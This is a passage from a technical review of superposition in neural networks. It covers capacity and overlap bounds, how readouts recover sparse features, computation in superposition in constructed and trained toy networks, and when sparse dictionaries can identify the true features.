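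Capacity can also be measured by counting distinguishable activation patterns. With unlimited precision, one dimension is enough for any number of on/off features. If feature $i$ has weight $2^{-i}$, the activation is a binary number whose $i$th digit after the point is $f_i$. No network can read the 100,000th digit of an activation, so Shi and colleagues assume that each coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$, and that two values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least $\delta$. A layer with $m$ coordinates then has at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ distinguishable patterns.

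With 256 levels per coordinate, our layer can carry up to 32,768 bits. Specifying which 50 of the 100,000 features are active takes only

$$\log_2 \binom{100{,}000}{50} \approx 616 \text{ bits}$$

*Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements* (2025) uses the same count to derive a minimum number of measurements. If each measurement returns a single bit, such as the sign of a weighted sum, recovery needs at least 616 measurements. Our layer has far more capacity than this minimum requires, but that doesn't establish whether a simple readout can find the active features.

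### The least possible overlap

More features than dimensions means some overlap, and we can calculate the minimum. Let every direction have length 1, and let $G = W^\top W$ be the Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products $w_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. Its rank is at most $m$, so at most $m$ of those eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, can differ from zero. The squares of all the entries of $G$ add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal:

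$$\sum_{i,j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \lambda_r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{m} \lambda_r\Big)^2 = \frac{d^2}{m}$$

The diagonal contributes $d$ to this sum. Subtracting it leaves

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

The sum covers $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

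$$\max_{i \ne j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet both bounds exactly. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of $\tfrac14$, for a total of $1.5 = 3(3-2)/2$, and the largest overlap is $\tfrac12$. For our layer, the Welch bound is about 0.015.

The derivation also works for readout vectors that differ from the feature directions, provided that $v_i \cdot w_i = 1$ for each feature. The squared cross-talk coefficients $(v_i \cdot w_j)^2$ still add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$, so a different linear readout can't lower the minimum without weakening some of the signals.

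However, overlap between two feature directions doesn't always cause cross-talk. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal directions $c_i$ and two extra ones, $a$ and $b$, and set

$$w_i = c_i + \lambda a, \qquad v_i = c_i + \lambda b$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's readout vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own direction. Yet $v_i \cdot w_i$ is still close to 1 and $v_i \cdot w_j$ close to zero. This requires longer vectors, and Garg and colleagues prove that the effect disappears as the lengths approach 1. A cluster of similar feature directions therefore does not by itself show that the features interfere.

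### Fifty active features in 4,096 dimensions

On average, random directions overlap almost as little as the best possible ones. Their mean squared overlap is $1/m$, which is 4% above the minimum for our layer. A typical overlap is therefore about 0.016, and the largest among the five billion pairs is about 0.1.

If we read each feature with its own direction, the earlier formula for the standard deviation of the cross-talk, with $k$ in place of $pd$, gives

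$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{4096}} \approx 0.11$$

Because there are 99,950 inactive features, the largest of their readings is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or nearly 0.5, even though one standard deviation is small next to a signal of 1. The lowest of the 50 active readings is typically about 0.75, so the readout needs a threshold between those two values to find the active features.

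The threshold should be closer to the active readings than to the inactive ones, because there are 2,000 times as many inactive features that could cross it by chance. With a threshold of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, the readout wrongly detects about 0.3 features per input on average and makes at least one mistake on roughly a quarter of inputs. With a threshold of 0.6, it wrongly detects 0.003 features per input and misses 0.006, so fewer than 1% of inputs have any error.

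These figures depend on the assumption that the cross-talk is normally distributed. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested a similar approximation in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions. The approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

The example is also favourable because every active feature has the value 1. A feature with the value 0.5 alongside 49 features at full strength would have a readout of about 0.5, which would usually fall below the threshold. Vompa points out that a separating threshold exists only if the smallest active value exceeds the largest error on an inactive feature plus the largest on an active one. Here the smallest active value would have to exceed about $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The layer can hold 100,000 on/off features, but at least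 with this readout, it can't hold that many if their strength varies widely.

### Linear probes on the same layer

A linear probe would give a very different impression of this layer. Shi and colleagues derive a limit for independent features with equal variance. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the readout vectors. Then $V^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, and even the closest such matrix to the identity leaves a squared error of $d - m$. A linear readout can therefore explain, on average, at most

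$$\frac{m}{d} = \frac{4{,}096}{100{,}000} \approx 4\%$$

of a feature's variance. (For two features in one dimension the same formula gives one half, as before.)

On the same layer, a threshold finds all the active features on over 99% of inputs, while the best linear estimates explain 4% of the variance. A feature that is active on one input in 2,000 has a standard deviation of 0.022, about a fifth of the cross-talk of 0.11, so a linear readout has to shrink all its readings to minimise squared error. If the directions reach the minimum total overlap, the best readout vector is the feature's own direction multiplied by $m/d$, and an active feature reads about 0.04. Without the shrinking, the average squared error would be 24 times as large.

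Whether a feature is "linearly readable" thus depends on how we measure the error. In most readings, the cross-talk is well below one half, which is small enough to detect a feature but far larger than the feature's own variation.

### Every combination, or almost every combination

Garg and colleagues ask for more than accuracy on typical inputs. They require a single linear map to read every feature to within $\epsilon$, for every set of $k$ active features and all values between $-1$ and 1. In our notation (they write $d$ for the width and $m$ for the number of features), a width of order

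$$k^2 \log d$$

is enough. To see why, make all overlaps smaller than $\epsilon/k$. Even if all $k$ contributions have the same sign, they add up to less than $\epsilon$. The number of directions with overlaps this small grows exponentially with $m\epsilon^2/k^2$, which is where the $k^2$ comes from.

They also prove that no linear readout can do much better. The width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

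The proof starts from the limited rank of $V^\top W$, which implies that if the layer is too narrow, any group of about $d/4k$ features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. By Turán's theorem on graphs, there are then enough such pairs that some feature receives more than $\epsilon/k$ of interference from each of at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together produces an error above $\epsilon$.

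Adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't help in this worst case. Both preserve the order of the readings, so if a feature sometimes reads higher when inactive than when active, no threshold can separate the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for on/off features with any such readout.

This seems to conflict with the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who find that the same kind of readout, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, can handle far more active features. In our notation (they write $d$ for the width and $n$ for the number of features), the readout finds exactly the right features with high probability when the expected number of active features is well below $m/\log d$. The required width is therefore roughly proportional to $k$ rather than $k^2$. But their theorem assumes that features are active independently, so it allows failures on a small fraction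 of inputs, while Garg and colleagues allow none.

When Ivanitskiy and colleagues also demand success on every input, they get about the square root of the width. Suppose that every overlap has the same size $\mu$. In the worst case, $k$ active features raise the reading of an absent one to $k\mu$, and the other $k-1$ active features lower the reading of a present one to $1 - (k-1)\mu$. A threshold fits between them only if

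$$k\mu + (k-1)\mu < 1$$

If all the overlaps in our layer were at the Welch bound of 0.0153, this would allow 33 active features. No set of directions has exactly these numbers, so 33 is only a rough guide. Random directions do worse, because each feature has some overlaps several times larger than average. For a typical feature, the nine others with the largest positive overlaps would raise its reading to about 0.56 when it is absent, and the eight with the largest negative overlaps would lower it to about 0.50 when it is present, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

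A readout that usually works with fifty active features can fail on some combinations of nine. These combinations almost never occur if features are independent, but they may be common if features with overlapping directions tend to occur together.

### Collisions and sparse optimisation

A threshold can fail to read back the features even when the activation vector still contains the information needed to recover them. Two sets of feature values, $f$ and $f'$, are impossible to tell apart only if they produce the same activation vector, that is, if $W(f - f') = 0$.

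The three directions at 120 degrees in the colour example collide in this way, because $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$. If three of our 100,000 directions are arranged like that, an input with all three active at equal strength has the same representation as one with none of them active, so no readout can distinguish the two. The other 4,094 dimensions don't help, because the three directions have no component in them. Good spacing doesn't help either, since these directions are already as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

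As with the colours, allowing at most two of the three features to be active rules out the collision, but only if feature values can't be negative. If they can, two active features can produce the same vector as the third alone, since $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$. In general, the difference between two vectors with at most $k$ active features has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so collisions are impossible if no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions adds up to zero. In $m$ dimensions, any $m+1$ directions have a combination that adds up to zero, so no linear code can avoid collisions if more than $m/2$ features can be active with arbitrary values. For our layer this limit is 2,048.

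Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements, strengthens this condition so that recovery is practical. *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps* (2012) discusses the usual version, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wf\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2$$

for every $f$ with a limited number of active features. The encoding must roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors, so it can't cancel them. If this holds for vectors with $2k$ active features and $\delta < \sqrt2 - 1$, then the solution with the smallest L1 norm among all those that reproduce $h$ is the correct one. A suitable random matrix has the property with a width of order

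$$k \log\frac{d}{k}$$

This covers every set of $k$ features, and the width still grows only in proportion to $k$. The readout is more powerful because it decodes overlapping features jointly, as iterative thresholding does, instead of reading each one separately.

*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that stable recovery from linear measurements needs at least this order of dimensions. A nonlinear encoding can use fewer. For example, it could list the 50 active features and their values, which takes 100 numbers. But as Vompa notes, a small error in such a list can point to an entirely different feature, whereas a small error in a linear code changes the readings only slightly.

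Standard sparse autoencoders encode with a single linear step and a nonlinearity, so they may miss features that sparse optimisation could recover. Vompa tested two encoders that refine their output over several steps. On an image model, running the first for 16 steps raised explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76 and roughly halved the increase in the model's loss. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the same encoder raised the loss increase from 0.10 to 0.13, while the second, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next, reduced it to 0.04. These results are consistent with the idea that a single step misses some features, but better reconstruction doesn't establish that the extra steps found the network's own features.

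### Constants in the width formulas

Formulas such as $k\log d$ describe how the required width grows but omit the constant factor needed to calculate it. For 100,000 features with 50 active, the difference between $k\log d$ and the required width is large.

| Readout | Inputs covered | Order of width | Formula alone | With constants from a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every set of 50 | $k^2 \log d$ | 29,000 | 550,000 |
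| Linear map and threshold | almost every set | $k \log d$ | 580 | 6,700 |
| Sparse optimisation | every set | $k \log(d/k)$ | 380 | depends on the matrix and the proof |

The first two rows allow an error of up to one half in each reading and a 1% chance that the random directions fail. The figure of 550,000 comes from the construction of Garg and colleagues, which is useless at this size because 100,000 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own dimension. The construction saves dimensions only when the number of features is much larger or fewer are active.

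The figure of 6,700 comes from Vompa's theorem, which fixes the set of active features before drawing the directions at random. Averaging over sets of active features then shows that a typical random set of directions works for most of them. The earlier calculation with a threshold of 0.6 suggests that 4,096 dimensions are enough. The formula alone gives 580 dimensions, but the cross-talk would then have a standard deviation of 0.29, and about 2,000 inactive features would cross the threshold.

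The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues has the same problem. The formula $m/\log d$ gives about 356 active features for our layer. With the constants included and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees only about 20, even if every overlap is at the Welch bound, and none for typical random directions. The layer can do better than this, since the guarantee is only a sufficient condition.

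Lower bounds can mislead too. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not rule out a layer of 4,096, even though it comes to about 4,900 without its constant. They don't specify the constant, and the theorem for continuous values requires an $\epsilon$ above 2.5 here, while the values are never larger than 1.

### What remains to be measured

These results settle one part of the dispute over sparse packing by showing that a layer can hold many more readable features than it has dimensions, without carefully arranged directions or an elaborate readout. They also show that an exponential number of directions can't be treated as a count of usable features.

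The accuracy of the readout depends heavily on how many features are active at once. If 500 were active in our layer instead of 50, the cross-talk would have a standard deviation of 0.35, and a threshold of 0.6 would wrongly detect about 4,300 features. Sparse optimisation might still succeed, but the single-step readout would be too inaccurate to use. As we saw, we can't infer the number of active features from the number of active latents in a dictionary, because the experimenter largely chooses how many latents are active.

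The directions and values of the features also matter. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes both sparse feature values and a "well-behaved" matrix in its formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. These assumptions need to be tested for a trained network. Training might avoid harmful collisions between features, or it might allow collisions between features that never occur together, where they do no harm.

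Correlations could make a trained layer better or worse than a random one. "December" can help a network read "Christmas", but Vompa points out that the network may also have to represent "Christmas in July". A failure on that phrase would hardly change an average over ordinary text. A test of sparse packing therefore has to check unusual combinations of features as well as common ones.

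## Whether networks compute with shared dimensions or only store features in them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. To recognise the phrase "social security", for example, a layer has to respond when both words are present but not when only one is. Researchers call it computation in superposition when a layer shares neurons between functions of this kind and so computes more of them than it has neurons. The sparse-packing view depends on something like this being true, since storing features is only useful if the network can compute with them.

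### Storing one feature and combining two

Storing a feature is easy because it takes only linear steps, which change the feature's direction but not its value.

An AND is different. Let $a$ and $b$ be two on/off features. For any linear readout $\alpha + \beta a + \gamma b$, the outputs for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the outputs for "only $a$" and "only $b$". For a correct AND, the first total is 1 and the second is 0, so a linear readout must be wrong by at least $\tfrac14$ in one of the four cases. A single ReLU neuron gets all four right:

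$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

Each new AND therefore seems to need its own neuron, and a layer has only $m$ of them.

Combining features also requires more accurate readings. A threshold can detect one on/off feature if every reading is off by less than $\tfrac12$. To detect an AND from the sum of two readings, each must be off by less than $\tfrac14$. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, readings were as low as 0.75 for present features and as high as 0.5 for absent ones. Two present features read at 0.75 add up to 1.5, and so do an absent feature read at 0.5 and a present one read at 1, so a threshold on the sum can't separate the two cases.

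Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, count a feature as represented only if a linear readout comes within a small error $\epsilon$ of its value on every input. They prove that it isn't enough for some threshold to separate "present" readings from "absent" ones. If the readings can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, there may be no ReLU layer that makes the AND of two such features separable.

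### Sharing neurons between all pairs

Hänni and colleagues studied a task they call universal AND. The input has $d$ on/off features, at most $k$ of which are active, and a layer has to compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

Their construction needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both features.

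Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each neuron connects to each feature with probability $q = 0.05$, and three features are active. Any two features then share about 25 neurons. The average readings for a pair are as follows.

| Active features in the pair | What the shared neurons output | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1, plus 1 if the third active feature also connects | 1.05 |
| one | 1 for each of the other two active features that connects | 0.10 |
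| neither | more than 0 only if at least two of the three active features connect | 0.007 |

When only one feature in the pair is active, each neuron is wrong about 10% of the time. Averaging 25 neurons gives a reading of 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always gives the right answer. The layer computes about fifty times as many ANDs as it has neurons.

For a fixed $k$, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. The main error is $(k-1)q$, and $q$ must be of order $1/\sqrt m$ for two features to share at least a few neurons. A width of order $1/\epsilon^2$, times a power of $\log d$, is therefore enough. The constants matter, as they do in the storage formulas. The proof uses $q = (\log d)^2/\sqrt m$, which would be 0.48 here. A pair with only one active feature would then give a readout of about 0.95, so the proof covers only much larger networks,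 although the construction works at this size.

So far, each input feature has had its own dimension. If the inputs share dimensions too, every neuron picks up cross-talk from all the features it reads. For random directions, this cross-talk has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{qdk/m}$. With $q$ near $1/\sqrt m$, it stays below 1 only if $m$ is larger than about $(kd)^{2/3}$. This rough calculation agrees with the paper's abstract, which gives a width of order $d^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. One of the paper's theorems gives a smaller width, $\sqrt d$.

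### Correcting errors between layers

In a deep network, the errors of one layer enter the next and may grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. It reads every feature, writes it to a new random set of neurons and rounds each neuron to a nearby whole number. The basic rounding step needs two ReLUs:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)$$

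This turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. With these layers, a network whose width is of order $d^{2/3}k^2$, up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a logical circuit with $d$ features per layer. The network is twice as deep as the circuit and is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit sparse.

Rounding works only because the features are on/off. If a feature's strength carried information, rounding 0.3 to 0 would destroy that information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say it is still unknown whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. They cite weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, where moving an activation vector a short distance hardly changes the output.

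### How many chosen ANDs fit

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead require a network to compute $g$ particular ANDs in a specified order. A different choice of ANDs is a different task. The weights determine which task the network performs, so there must be at least as many settings of the weights as there are tasks.

For example, there are about $499{,}500^{1000}$ ways to choose 1,000 ANDs in order from the pairs of 1,000 features. Specifying one of them takes about 18,900 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is at least 2,366 weights, so a single square matrix would need a width of at least 49. In general, the weights need on the order of $g \log g$ bits. A fixed number of square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight then needs a width of at least order

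$$\sqrt{g \log g}$$

A bound of the same order holds if the network is allowed to be wrong on a small enough fixed fraction of inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network uses its weights.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction of width $\sqrt g \log g$, which is close to this minimum. It assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. The neurons have an offset of −1, so they respond only if both inputs are active, apart from interference that later steps remove. This works well if each input takes part in only a few ANDs. For inputs that take part in many, the construction gives each input a reusable set of neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do. It needs only a fixed number of layers and makes no errors, so copies can run in sequence. But the basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and extending it to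 $k$ active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows as $k2^k\log d$.

The two papers' results may appear to conflict, because the lower bound is more than $d$ neurons if $g$ includes every pair, while universal AND needs only a power of $\log d$ neurons.

| Result | Task | Do inputs share dimensions? | Order of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | every pair of $d$ features | no | a power of $\log d$ |
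| Hänni and colleagues, deep network | a circuit with $d$ features per layer | yes | $d^{2/3}k^2$ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | $g$ chosen pairs | either | $\sqrt{g\log g}$ |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | $g$ chosen pairs | yes | $\sqrt g\log g$ |

The bound doesn't apply to universal AND because it is a single task, so the weights don't have to encode which task was chosen. The neuron count also leaves out most of the weights. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the readout has 499,500 vectors, one for each pair, and the input matrix isn't square. If later layers had to select particular ANDs and write them back into a narrow layer, their weights would have to encode that selection. The deep network does have to compute chosen functions, and its width of $d^{2/3}k^2$ is above the lower bound for $d$ chosen ANDs.

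The lower bound means that a network of width $m$ can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ chosen features, however sparse they are. It can store many more, because the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the width when the number of active features is fixed. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights is a good guide to how many features a network computes. Hänni and colleagues expect $m^2$ usable features, up to logarithmic factors, and recommend that dictionaries grow with the square of the width. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 17 million latents.

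### The first trained examples

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. The first trained example was a small network that Elhage and colleagues taught to compute absolute values. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, because

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that a hidden layer of ReLU neurons trained to reproduce its inputs avoided the nonlinearity whenever possible. When the neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. When the task was changed to computing absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity, the network learned to do it with shared neurons.

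Newgas (2025) objects in *Compressed Computation* that the hidden layer in such experiments is also narrower than the input, which makes it hard to separate shared computation from shared storage. Newgas instead trained networks on universal AND, giving every input and output its own dimension and restricting only the number of neurons. In the main setting, 1,000 neurons had to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, three of which were active at a time.

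The networks succeeded, but they connected every neuron to every input, unlike the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each connection had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of a neuron's inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For a given pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on those two inputs. With an offset of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows.

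| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout averages out over the many neurons in each group. The network learned this solution even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

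This circuit combines sparse features using dense weights. Every neuron contributes to every output, so a search for a small set of neurons behind each AND would fail. The result depends on sparsity, however, and once ten or more inputs were active, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as outputting about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Newgas also weighted the training loss so that the rare cases with both inputs active counted as much as the common ones, which ordinary training might not do.

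### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

A separate dispute concerns a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built it for *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method of weight decomposition. The network has 100 inputs, mostly zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. Fixed random unit vectors embed the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the same vectors read the outputs. The residual stream carries $x_i$ forward, so the layer in between has to compute the 100 ReLUs with only 50 neurons.

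An obvious solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower squared error than this solution. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended too little on sparsity to count as computation in superposition. They couldn't settle the question, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. Let the columns of $W$ be the 100 input directions. Reading the stream gives $W^\top W x$ rather than $x$, because the directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. To make up the difference, the 50 neurons have to produce

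$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W^\top W$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of every input into every output.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual stream and trained the 50 neurons directly on this target, which let them change $M$. Ignoring a feature costs an average squared error of $\tfrac16$ whenever the feature is active, so computing half the features perfectly and ignoring the others costs $\tfrac1{12}$, or 0.083 per feature. They found that:

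- With $M = 0$, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than 0.083.
- With random numbers in $M$, they beat it again, so the particular overlaps didn't matter.
- The loss fell as the entries of $M$ grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and rose again when they were much larger.
- When a network trained with mixing continued training on clean targets, its loss went straight back to 0.083.

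The last result rules out the possibility that mixing only helps training find a shared solution that would also work without mixing. A likely explanation is that sharing neurons always produces cross-talk, and here some of that cross-talk is part of the target. The trained weights support this. The linear map from inputs to outputs through the neurons closely followed the entries of $M$, and the neurons mostly used the 50 eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues.

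The "probably" in the title is justified. Weights built from $M$ alone also beat 0.083, but by less than the trained network does, so part of the trained network's advantage remains unexplained. Bhagat and colleagues didn't recalculate the 0.083 baseline for targets that include mixing, either. The experiment with $M = 0$ depends on neither point and is the strongest evidence that this network wasn't computing in superposition.

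### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the clean task and changed the loss. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons, no offsets and no residual stream, and has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each active with probability 0.02. They trained it to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square.

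This change favours spreading errors out. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01 respectively. Ignoring half the features causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones.

Under squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under fourth-power error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half the functions would have made the fourth-power loss 28 times as large, or 26 times with the best constant guess for the ignored ones. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the errors similarly evenly.

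In this solution, each feature has a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The input weights are about 0.34 on a feature's own neurons and −0.02 elsewhere, and the output weights roughly invert the input weights. To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every case, the other feature then had the largest output. They also replaced the weights with three numbers, one for weights inside a codeword, one for those outside and one for the scale of the output. The resulting network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one.

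This is much better evidence than the original network provided, because there is no mixing to explain the low loss, and the codewords explain most of it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the random input directions, the network learned the same solution. Its outputs are still approximate, since the output for an active feature is about 19% too low, which reduces the leakage into other outputs.

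Other small networks learn similar codes. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network to identify which items in a large vocabulary were active. It learned something close to a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set in which each item switches on a few positions that it shares with other items. In *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the handcrafted mechanism.

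### Readable features that nobody trained

Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of two features can be read from a layer even when its weights are random. Their proof assumes normally distributed weights and no offsets, and again uses a width of order $1/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. For features $a$ and $b$, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

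Suppose the weights have variance 1 and no other features are active. If only $a$ is active, neurons whose two weights have the same sign and neurons whose weights have opposite signs both average 0.40, so the difference between the groups is zero. If both features are active, the same-sign neurons average 0.80, while the opposite-sign neurons average 0.33 because their two weights partly cancel. The difference between the groups therefore signals the AND without any training.

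A successful probe for "$a$ and $b$" therefore doesn't show that a network learned to compute the combination, or that any later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) could read arbitrary XORs from language models. An XOR is true if exactly one of two properties is present, and as in the mixed-selectivity example, a linear readout can obtain it wherever it can read both features and their AND. Hänni and colleagues add that the latents of sparse autoencoders may also correspond to properties that the network never uses.

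### From small networks to language models

Computation in superposition is therefore possible, and training can find it in small networks. Whether it happens depends on the loss as well as on sparsity, since the same 50 neurons computed in superposition under one loss but not under another. It isn't known whether training a language model to predict the next token favors computing many functions slightly inaccurately over computing fewer accurately.

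The closest evidence from language models comes from three Pythia neurons whose sum detected "social security", much like the average over shared neurons in universal AND. But that experiment covered only 21 phrases and didn't test whether later layers use the sum. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also leave open whether shared codes persist in networks with several layers, and whether those networks contain anything like the error-correcting layers.

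## When a sparse dictionary can recover the true features

Most of the capacity results above assume that the readout uses the true feature directions. For a trained network, we also have to estimate those directions. They are identifiable if the data and our assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from their order, sign and scale, which never affect the reconstruction.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

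Suppose that features 1 and 2 are both active on every input, with values that vary. For any number $c$,

$$f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 = (f_1 - c f_2)\,w_1 + f_2\,(w_2 + c\,w_1)$$

A dictionary with the directions $w_1$ and $w_2 + c\,w_1$ therefore reconstructs every vector exactly, as the true dictionary does. Both dictionaries use two active latents, so preferring sparser codes doesn't help us choose between them. More data doesn't help either, because the equation holds for every input.

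Suppose feature 2 sometimes occurs without feature 1. On those inputs the true dictionary needs one active latent and the other needs two, so sparsity favours the true direction for feature 2. More generally, if every input that contains feature $i$ also contains feature $j$, we can add a multiple of $w_j$ to $w_i$ and correct the coefficient of $j$ without activating any more latents. Sparsity can therefore determine $w_i$ only if no other feature is present in every input that contains $i$.

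One condition for recovering the true features is that supports vary across inputs, where an input's support is its set of active features. No feature has to occur alone. For example, if some inputs contain features 1 and 2 and others contain 1 and 3, their activation vectors fill two planes. If the three feature directions are linearly independent, these planes meet only along $w_1$, the direction of feature 1.

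### The spark condition

Even when the directions are known, collisions can prevent us from recovering the values. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three sum to zero. By the earlier argument, avoiding collisions requires a spark greater than $2k$.

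Directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely have the largest possible spark, $m+1$. Checking the spark of a particular matrix is much harder. For 100,000 features with 50 active, we would have to test about $10^{342}$ sets of 100 directions. The largest overlap $\mu$ between two directions is much easier to compute, and any set of fewer than $1 + 1/\mu$ unit directions is independent. With $\mu = 0.1$, this guarantees a unique answer only when at most five features are active.

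Klindt and colleagues cite Hillar and Sommer (2015) for a theorem that combines these conditions. If the spark exceeds $2k$ and the data contain enough examples with enough different supports, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every vector exactly with at most $k$ active latents has the true directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical method will find such a dictionary.

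### Three steps from a network to its features

These results also assume that activations are sums of sparse features. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) try to justify this assumption in three steps. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the features up to linear mixing. Sparse coding then separates the mixture, and interpretability tests are used to assess the result.

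The theorem behind the linear step assumes that each input's feature values form a point on a sphere, that these points cluster by class, and that an invertible function turns each point into an input such as an image. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the activations are a linear function of the feature values. However, the theorem requires as many dimensions as features, and the values on the sphere are usually dense. The sparse-coding step instead assumes more features than dimensions, with few active at once. Because of this mismatch, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint, we can't directly apply one theorem after the other.

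The interpretability step assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than any mixture. A neuron that responds to elephants is easier to describe than one that responds to elephants and balls, but the experiments on untrained transformers showed that a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned.

### The complete and sparse regimes

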